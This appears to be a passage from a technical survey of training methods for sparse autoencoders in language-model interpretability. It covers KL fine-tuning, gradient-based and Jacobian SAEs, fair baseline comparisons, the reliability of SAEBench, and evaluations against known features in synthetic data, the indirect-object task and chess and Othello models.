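End-to-end training takes a lot of compute partly because it rules out common ways to save it. Training an ordinary SAE requires running only the layers up to the SAE's own, and a researcher can store the activations and reuse them to train many SAEs. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimates that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute with end-to-end training.

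Karvonen's alternative is to train an SAE normally and add the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, 5% of the run in his main comparison:

loss = ½ (‖h − ĥ‖² + α · KL)

α = ‖h − ĥ‖² / KL

The weight α is recalculated for every batch, so the two terms always have the same size and the total equals the old reconstruction loss. Settings such as the sparsity penalty can stay the same. Karvonen found that the ratio of the two losses varied between 50 and 1,000 across setups, so a fixed weight would need tuning. The gradient calculation has to treat α as a constant, because otherwise KL would cancel, leaving only the reconstruction loss.

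This short fine-tuning removed 20–50% of the increase in cross-entropy caused by the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At k = 20 it did worse and hadn't converged. This isn't a direct comparison with Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs, because Karvonen's end-to-end baseline includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer and neither of their losses does. The extra term helps against spurious latents because it keeps ĥ near h. An SAE that starts fine-tuning with a good reconstruction also has less opportunity to reproduce the output through a different path in the network.

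Much of the improvement may have little to do with finding better features. Karvonen also left the SAE unchanged and trained a small correction to its output, such as

ĥ′ = ĥ + ABĥ

where A and B are narrow matrices, so that AB can change ĥ in only a few directions. This gave roughly 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning, and applying it after fine-tuning added almost nothing. Since every latent still fires on exactly the same inputs, the SAE hasn't discovered anything new about when a feature is present. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share a simple error that several methods can correct. This weakens the inference from lower cross-entropy to more important features, although Braun and colleagues' larger gains in L0 may not have the same cause.

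Later papers have adopted parts of this method. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) follows Karvonen in scaling a loss term to match the reconstruction loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) fine-tunes only the decoder, on reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the KL divergence. Because the encoder is frozen, fine-tuning can change what each latent adds to the reconstruction but not when it fires, which makes this setup useful for separating the two effects.

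### What preserving the output leaves undecided

Karvonen also tested the SAEs on SAEBench, with mixed results. Fine-tuning ReLU SAEs improved sparse probing and causal editing but worsened spurious correlation removal. The changes were smaller for TopK SAEs, with spurious correlation removal improving and causal editing getting worse.

SAEs trained end-to-end from the beginning did notably worse than ordinary ones on several tests, including absorption and causal editing, despite similar cross-entropy. Karvonen suggests that correlations between neighboring tokens may harm training with a KL loss, because this training can't shuffle activations from different texts. But all the SAEs in this comparison processed the data in the same order, so the lack of shuffling alone can't explain the gap. He also suggests that end-to-end SAEs may be more faithful to the network's computation, while SAEs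 with tidier concepts score higher on the tests. This explanation would be more convincing if end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds learned the same latents.

There is no reason to expect an end-to-end loss to prevent absorption. The KL and downstream terms depend on the latents only through ĥ, so if two SAEs produce the same reconstructions, the network's later computation is identical for both, even if their latents represent different features. In the earlier examples, the composed and absorbing latents reconstructed every activation exactly, so their KL divergence is zero, as it is for the correct latents. The L1 penalty is still lower for the wrong latents.

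An end-to-end loss therefore helps determine which parts of an activation an SAE reconstructs when it can't reconstruct everything, but it doesn't directly guide how the SAE divides those parts into latents. This limits what the method can do about spurious latents, even if the problem of different paths is completely solved.

### Gradients in the selection rule

Olmo and colleagues keep the ordinary reconstruction loss and change which latents may fire. Their gradient SAE (g-SAE) is a TopK SAE that ranks latents by

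scoreᵢ = zᵢ (1 + β|dᵢ · ∇ℓ|)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target network's next-token loss with respect to the activation. The score only decides which latents fire, and those that do keep their original values zᵢ.

For example, let β = 100,000, as in the paper. One latent has an activation of 1 and a gradient term |d · ∇ℓ| of 0.00001, so its score is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Another has an activation of 0.6 and a gradient term of 0.00004, so its score is 0.6 × (1 + 4) = 3. With k = 1, an ordinary TopK SAE would select the first latent, while a g-SAE would select the second. Latents that aren't selected receive no gradient, so training adapts the dictionary to directions that influence the output.

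On layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and damaged the network's predictions slightly less. At k = 32, g-SAEs had 34% dead latents, compared with 43% for TopK. Three human raters, who didn't know which SAE a latent came from, found latents from the two types of SAE similarly interpretable.

The largest difference was in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues identified the tokens its decoder direction most favors, added the direction to the network's activations, and measured how much more likely those tokens became. The average increase was over five times as large for g-SAEs, with less effect on other tokens. The most influential latents were about equally strong in both SAEs, but fewer g-SAE latents had no effect. The steering test is better evidence than a low KL divergence because it isn't part of the loss, but it only measures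 the latents' immediate effect on particular tokens.

The selection rule is limited by its use of gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes. Olmo and colleagues note that networks may be insensitive to small changes around an activation but respond to larger ones. Using the SAE also requires a backward pass through the later layers for each text, even after training.

A more serious concern is that the next-token loss depends on the actual next token, so whether a latent fires on one token depends partly on a token the network hasn't processed yet. The choice of latents could pass some information about the later token into the reconstruction, which might account for part of the small improvement in predictions. This dependence also makes it harder to interpret a latent as something the network represents at that point. A gradient based on the network's own predicted token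 would avoid this problem.

### Sparse connections between latents

*Jacobian SAEs* apply sparsity to the computation itself. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two TopK SAEs together, one on the input x of an MLP layer and one on its output y. They want each output latent to depend on only a few input latents, so the loss penalizes the strength of these dependencies:

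loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here ŷ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. Jᵢⱼ measures how much output latent i changes for a small change in input latent j, and the matrix of these values is the Jacobian.

With 32,000 latents in each SAE, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. But only k latents are active on each side, so all but k² entries are zero, which leaves 1,024 when k = 32. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. On Pythia 70M, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty added about 9% to the time needed to train two SAEs.

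At a moderate λ, the Jacobian became far sparser while reconstruction quality dropped only slightly and interpretability scores stayed about the same. At high λ, reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE.

The Jacobian measures the effect of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues checked whether it also predicts the effect of larger ones. They lowered an active input latent by 1 (a typical value was 2.5), and the output latent changed by almost exactly the predicted amount in 97.7% of cases. A near-zero entry therefore usually means that the input latent has little influence on the output latent.

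They also compared trained networks with randomized ones, which average interpretability scores had failed to distinguish in Heap and colleagues' larger models. The Jacobians were always sparser in the trained networks, and the penalty had a larger relative effect there. This is good evidence that the method captures something the network learned.

It isn't evidence that each latent is a single feature. Suppose the MLP copies two perpendicular features, w₁ and w₂, to its output without mixing them, and both are on at strength 1. Each SAE can represent them with separate latents or with one composed latent along (w₁ + w₂)/√2:

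| Input SAE | Output SAE | Sum of Jacobian entries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 2 |
| Composed | Separate | 1.41 |
| Composed | Composed | 1 |

The penalty is lowest when both SAEs merge the features, even though the MLP processes them independently. This example doesn't show that Jacobian SAEs compose features more often than ordinary ones, because a real TopK SAE would use the freed latent for something else, which might add connections. But the same incentive applies to absorption on inputs where both features are on. Farnik and colleagues cite absorption as unlikely to reflect the network's computation, and the first-letter test would show whether their penalty reduces it or makes it worse.

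The method currently covers one MLP layer at a time, requires TopK, and uses a formula for the older type of MLP found in GPT-2 and Pythia. Farnik and colleagues expect that extending it to newer MLPs will be fairly easy.

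## How should reconstruction be weighed against regularization?

Most of these methods require an SAE to do something besides reconstruct activations. In principle, this can only worsen the best reconstruction the SAE could achieve. Yet reconstruction improved in several of the experiments.

### Why a penalty can improve reconstruction

Let R be the reconstruction loss of a TopK SAE, R₀ the lowest R possible for an SAE of this size and k, and P a penalty with a fixed weight α. Ordinary training minimizes R, and regularized training minimizes R + αP. The SAE that minimizes R + αP usually has a reconstruction loss slightly above R₀, because a small increase in R allows a larger decrease in αP.

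The amount it gives up depends on α. Suppose R and P depend on a single number θ:

R = R₀ + (θ − 1)²

P = θ

The sum R + αP is lowest at θ = 1 − α/2. Compared with the best reconstruction, P is then α/2 lower and R is α²/4 higher. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 makes the reduction in P ten times as large, but makes the increase in R a hundred times as large, from 0.0025 to 0.25. A weaker penalty therefore raises R less for each unit reduction in P. It can even leave reconstruction unchanged if many dictionaries reconstruct equally well and the penalty only determines which of them is learned. This is probably why the L1 penalty that Delisle and Tan added to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 hardly affected reconstruction.

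In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and a penalty can also change how far short it stops. In a hypothetical example, the lowest possible reconstruction loss is 0.100, and training without a penalty reaches 0.130. With a penalty, the reconstruction loss at the optimum is 0.105, and training reaches 0.112. The penalty raises the loss at the optimum by 0.005 but lowers the loss that training reaches by 0.018, because training gets much closer to the optimum.

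Researchers can't observe the optimum directly, but they can test the penalty's effect by turning it off in the finished SAE and continuing training. The baseline should get the same extra training at the same learning rate. If the baseline catches up, the penalty only made training faster. If it stays behind, the penalty probably led training to a better solution. Any amount by which the regularized SAE's loss falls more than the baseline's is a rough estimate of how much the penalty was raising the loss.

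The researcher should also repeat any tests of the latents after this extra training, since the improvement may not last without the penalty. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, some latents of a stable dictionary moved toward less reproducible directions during further training.

The path that training takes can also make reconstruction worse. In another GPT-2 experiment, Delisle and Tan left the TopK loss unchanged but initialized one decoder direction along PC1, the direction with most of the variance. Among the 50 most important latents, the share that recurred across seeds rose from 5.5% to 68%, but the median unexplained variance outside PC1 also rose, from 0.149 to 0.165. Since the loss and architecture were the same, the best achievable reconstruction was too, so the increase in unexplained variance must have come from the solution that training reached.

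### What a fair comparison holds equal

For SAEs with an L1 penalty or a learned threshold, an additional penalty can lower the reconstruction loss just by letting more latents fire, so comparisons have to be made at the same L0.

Suppose a baseline SAE has an explained variance of 0.80 at an L0 of 40 and 0.84 at an L0 of 60, and a regularized SAE has 0.82 at an L0 of 55. A straight line between the two baseline points gives 0.80 + (15/20) × 0.04 = 0.83 at an L0 of 55, so the regularized SAE is 0.01 below the line, even though it explains more variance than the baseline at an L0 of 40. The true gap is probably slightly larger, because explained variance usually rises more slowly as L0 increases, which puts the baseline's curve above the line.

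*SAEBench* recommends training both methods at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. Tests of the latents should also compare the methods across these values, because in its experiments a higher L0 reduced absorption and improved causal editing, while a lower L0 often helped interpretability. A penalty could therefore seem to reduce absorption when all it does is raise L0.

The number of live latents matters for a similar reason. SAEBench reports that widening dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A penalty that kills most latents might therefore reduce absorption just by shrinking the dictionary. As with the weight penalty, a narrower baseline would test this. If a method prevents latents from dying, the baseline should be wider. For example, a baseline with 20% dead latents needs 5,120 latents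 to keep 4,096 alive. Comparing methods at equal total width still helps someone choose between them, but it doesn't show that each live latent is better.

The baseline should also get as much compute as the method it is compared with, used in whichever way helps it most: longer training, a wider dictionary or a choice among several seeds.

Tuning α can introduce a bias that is easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher tries eight values of α, keeps the best, and compares it with a single baseline run. Even if α has no effect, the best of eight runs will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If explained variance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, this selection alone produces an apparent gain of about 0.007. Retraining with the chosen α from new seeds removes this bias. A fair comparison also requires a similar search over the baseline's settings,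 such as its learning rate.

### What SAEBench measures

Reconstruction at a matched L0 is still only one measure, so SAEBench compares over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on eight measures. Six have already come up: loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, causal editing (which the benchmark calls RAVEL) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), which removes an unwanted cue such as gender from a classifier. The other two also test whether an experimenter can remove one concept without disturbing others. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several classes, then sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero. The score is high if only that class's classifier gets worse. Unlearning forces latents associated with biology to negative values and measures whether the network loses its knowledge of biology but keeps the rest.

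Better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably improve the other scores. On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven SAE types. At an L0 of 40 to 200, however, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, causal editing, SCR and TPP. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, recovered more loss than P-annealing SAEs but consistently had more absorption. P-annealing gradually changes the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents.

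These results compare different architectures, so they don't show that a small change to one architecture would have the same trade-off. The advantage on SCR also disappeared with Pythia 160M. The researchers suspect that this smaller network represents professions and demographic attributes less clearly, which would make tests based on those concepts less informative.

SAEBench recommends against combining the eight measures into a single score, because people use SAEs for different purposes and some measures are much noisier than others.

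### Can the benchmarks detect a better dictionary?

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later tested six of its measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first evaluated the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds for the evaluation. Since the SAE never changed, any difference between the scores was noise. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single evaluations that is unlikely to be noise, by the usual 95% standard:

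| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents set to zero | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents set to zero | 0.094 | 0.083 |

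SAEBench's standard probing test uses five datasets, which is too few for a single comparison to establish a difference of 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of that size, averaged over three seeds, between a fully trained SAE and one with a frozen random decoder. This limit accounts only for noise in the evaluation, and retraining the SAE from another seed adds more.

This extra noise matters most for regularization, because studying it usually involves comparing small variations of the same SAE. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance: four reconstruction measures, two versions of the larger probing test, and the overall editing score. On several others, including the standard one-latent probing test, a different variant scored best with each seed,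 so a researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen among them more or less at random.

A test with low noise can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on synthetic activations whose true features were known. There were 16,384 of these features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. For each SAE, he compared benchmark scores with the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, matched one-to-one.

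Sparse probing tracked the true features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 when a single latent had to detect a single feature. For features too rare for the SAE to be expected to learn them, the correlation was close to zero, as it should be. But with 16 latents the test saturated, and nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

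TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting of ten latents. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at ten latents, but −0.64 at 500. Even at ten, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than an artificial SAE with exactly the right directions and activations. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted concept, so setting nine others to zero can only remove useful information.

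Chanin also objects that SCR and TPP scores can fall as training continues, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. This is weaker evidence against the tests, because more training can make an SAE worse in some ways, such as by increasing absorption. The synthetic results are more convincing because the right answer is known.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. This casts doubt on two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led, and on the SCR results for aligned training and for fine-tuning with the KL term. The study could not validate automated interpretability or causal editing, because synthetic vectors have no text to describe and no facts to edit. Chanin left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to measure general quality.

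The synthetic data also shows that better reconstruction can come with worse features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which introduced this data, tested Matching Pursuit SAEs. These choose latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. They reduced their reconstruction error by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more powerful encoders overfit easily.

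### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

Even with a single training method, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the latents are still changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. Most other SAEBench scores showed no steady trend, and feature absorption was often lower with less data.

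The latents themselves continued to move toward those of the reference SAE. A latent is a *strict match* if it passes Paulo and Belrose's test for shared latents, in which the encoder and decoder matchings must give it the same partner with high similarity. It has a *consistent partner* if the two matchings agree, however low the similarities are. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Tokens | BatchTopK: consistent partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: consistent partner | ReLU: strict match |
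|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A BatchTopK SAE trained on 25 million tokens could pass a reconstruction comparison even though 83% of its latents have no strict match. Short runs may be enough to compare reconstruction, but they provide much less evidence about individual latents.

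The figures for consistent partners are less impressive than they look. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents, this would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. If they did, a latent could have a consistent partner because both latents still resemble their shared initial weights. One of these pairs has a similarity below 0.2, and its two latents have different descriptions.

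The maximum possible rate of strict matches is also unclear. Training a second SAE on 500 million tokens with a different seed would show this. The maximum might well be far below 100%, since Paulo and Belrose found only 42% agreement after 8 billion tokens.

The experiment also doesn't clearly isolate the effect of the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues say that every run had the same number of training steps, but also that each run used each activation only once. These statements conflict, because with their batch size of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, while one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000. If each activation was used only once, the SAEs trained on less data also had far fewer updates.

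Finally, whether results are "very close" depends on the scale used to compare them. In one ReLU configuration, loss recovered was 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. The share of the loss left unrecovered was therefore 40% larger in the shorter run, even though its L0 was higher (1,400 versus 1,290).

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data must end up with the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. As the amount of data grows, both their encoder and decoder directions converge, up to reordering, if four conditions hold:

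1. Both runs have the same objective, including the architecture, preprocessing, sparsity rule, loss weights and weighting of the data.
2. In both runs, the average loss on the sample converges to the expected loss for all SAEs at once.
3. Training approaches the best solution for its sample as the amount of data grows.
4. The best solution is *identifiable*: every SAE that minimizes the expected loss has the same directions, up to reordering, and other sets of directions are clearly worse.

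More data helps meet the second condition but not the fourth. If many dictionaries are equally good, two runs can both succeed and still learn different ones, as with the interchangeable latents that reconstruct PC1. A penalty can meet the fourth condition by making one of these dictionaries better than the rest. It can also help with the third by making the optimum easier to reach.

But none of the four conditions requires the common dictionary to be correct. They can all hold even when the best solution is a composed latent, as in the two-feature example. The definition of identifiability in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) doesn't require correctness either. Under it, an SAE is identifiable if independent training runs on infinite data are guaranteed to produce approximately the same dictionary and activations, up to the order and sign of the latents.

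### Known features in real networks

To check for correctness without using synthetic activations, a researcher needs a real network with some known features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) built a reference dictionary for one task in GPT-2 Small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the network that do this and the three pieces of information they use: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the names appear.

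For each possible value v of these attributes, the supervised dictionary has one direction:

u_v = (average activation when the attribute is v) − (average activation overall)

The reconstruction is the overall average plus the three directions that apply to the sentence. To make the network treat Mary as Anna, the researchers subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for Anna. The network then made the same prediction at least 80% of the time as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence about Anna. For the repeated name, this agreement is weak evidence that the edit worked, because the prediction was the same without any edit in most cases.

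Makelov and colleagues then tried the same edits with SAEs. They let an algorithm choose which latents to remove and add for each sentence, so that the test wouldn't favor SAEs whose latents happened to match the three attributes. In SAEs trained on sentences from the task, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the non-repeated name. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often required editing 32 or more.

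Freezing the decoders of the task-trained SAEs at random directions made editing much worse. Editing therefore distinguishes learned decoders from random ones better than tests on which frozen baselines do well. But SAEs trained on web text were no better for editing than the frozen ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the web-text SAEs, because the frozen SAEs were trained on the task's own sentences. The researchers also hadn't tuned their SAEs extensively, and some recovered as little as 40% of the loss. Still, researchers usually train SAEs on general text, and this result gives little reason to trust such SAEs for precise edits.

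One failure, which the researchers call *feature occlusion*, came from the reconstruction loss. In one part of the network, the repeated and non-repeated names affected the output about equally, but the directions for the non-repeated name were slightly longer. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs found latents for many of the non-repeated names and few of the repeated ones. When the researchers shrank the longer directions, the SAEs found latents for more of the repeated names.

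Squared error makes such an effect likely. If one feature has a strength of 1.2 and another a strength of 1, omitting the first adds 1.44 to the error and omitting the second adds 1, even if the network relies on both equally. Slightly worse reconstruction would be worthwhile here if it allowed the SAE to represent both.

Board games provide many more known features. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used networks trained to predict moves in written records of chess and Othello games. Linear probes can read the position of the pieces from these networks' activations almost perfectly, so the researchers know what an SAE could find. For chess, they listed 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each combination of piece and square.

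They measured two things. *Coverage* takes the latent that best detects each property and averages the scores over all properties. The score is F1, which is high only if the latent fires in most cases where the property holds and in few others. *Board reconstruction* tries to recover the whole board from the latents that are at least 95% reliable when they fire, even if each of them misses many cases. These are the best scores:

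| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike average interpretability scores, coverage and board reconstruction both clearly separate trained networks from random ones. The gap between them also shows that the SAEs captured most of the information about the board without dividing it into the expected parts. For example, an SAE might have no single latent for a knight on f3, but several that each fire when the knight is there and some other piece is on a particular square. Together they can reveal where the knight is, so board reconstruction is high, but each is a composed latent, so coverage is low.

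The two measures also showed a difference that the usual ones did not. At the same L0, SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on loss recovered, but those with 8,192 had better coverage and board reconstruction.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the list of properties themselves, so the earlier objection to judging SAEs by board positions applies here too. These networks would still be a good place to test penalties against composition, because a penalty that works should raise coverage at the same L0, and the linear probes show how much coverage could improve.

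### The methods side by side

The table covers methods that add a penalty, a constraint or a new loss. Its rows aren't a ranking, because the experiments used different networks, dictionary sizes and L0 values, and few matched compute or tuning.

| Method | What it penalizes or constrains | Effect on reconstruction | Effect on feature measures | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual feature regularization | Dissimilar dictionaries; restarts SAEs with many inactive latents | On GPT-2, loss 17.5% lower at k = 6 and 8.6% higher at k = 30 | Recovered more known features in synthetic data | One full training run per additional SAE, plus comparing every pair |
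| L1 added to TopK | Total activation of the latents | Almost none on GPT-2 with a small penalty; much worse on Pythia 1.4B with a large one | Top 50 latents shared across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9% on GPT-2 | Almost none |
| Archetypal SAE | Decoder directions far from averages of real activations | Slightly worse | Better separation of objects in images; a shared start explains much of the agreement between seeds | Clustering the activations first |
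| Aligned training | Requires an inner product of 1 between each latent's encoder and decoder directions | Better for ReLU SAEs at matched L0 | More agreement between seeds, partly from fewer dead latents | Almost none |
| Weight penalty | Large encoder and decoder weights | No comparison at equal numbers of live latents | Shared fraction rose from 2% to 35%, but live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699 | Almost none |
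| C²R | Similar decoder directions, weighted by activation over a batch | No measurable change in KL score | Absorption fell from 0.191 to 0.066 on Gemma 2 2B | About 10% more training time |
| MetaSAE penalty | Decoder directions that a smaller SAE can rebuild | Loss 9.3% higher | Correlation between latents fell by up to 7.5%; slightly better descriptions | Training a second, smaller SAE |
| End-to-end loss | Changes in the network's output | Poor at the SAE's own layer; similar output with an L0 of 27.5 instead of 69.4 | Latents depend heavily on the seed | 2 to 3.5 times the training time |
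| End-to-end loss with downstream terms | Changes in the output and in later layers | Similar output with an L0 of 36.8 instead of 69.4 | Agreement between seeds similar to ordinary SAEs | 2 to 3.5 times the training time |
| KL fine-tuning | Changes in the output, for the last 5% of training | 20–50% less added cross-entropy | Mixed results on SAEBench | Running the later layers during fine-tuning |
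| Jacobian SAE | Dependence of output latents on input latents | Slightly worse with a moderate penalty | Sparser connections; interpretability about the same | A second SAE, plus about 9% |
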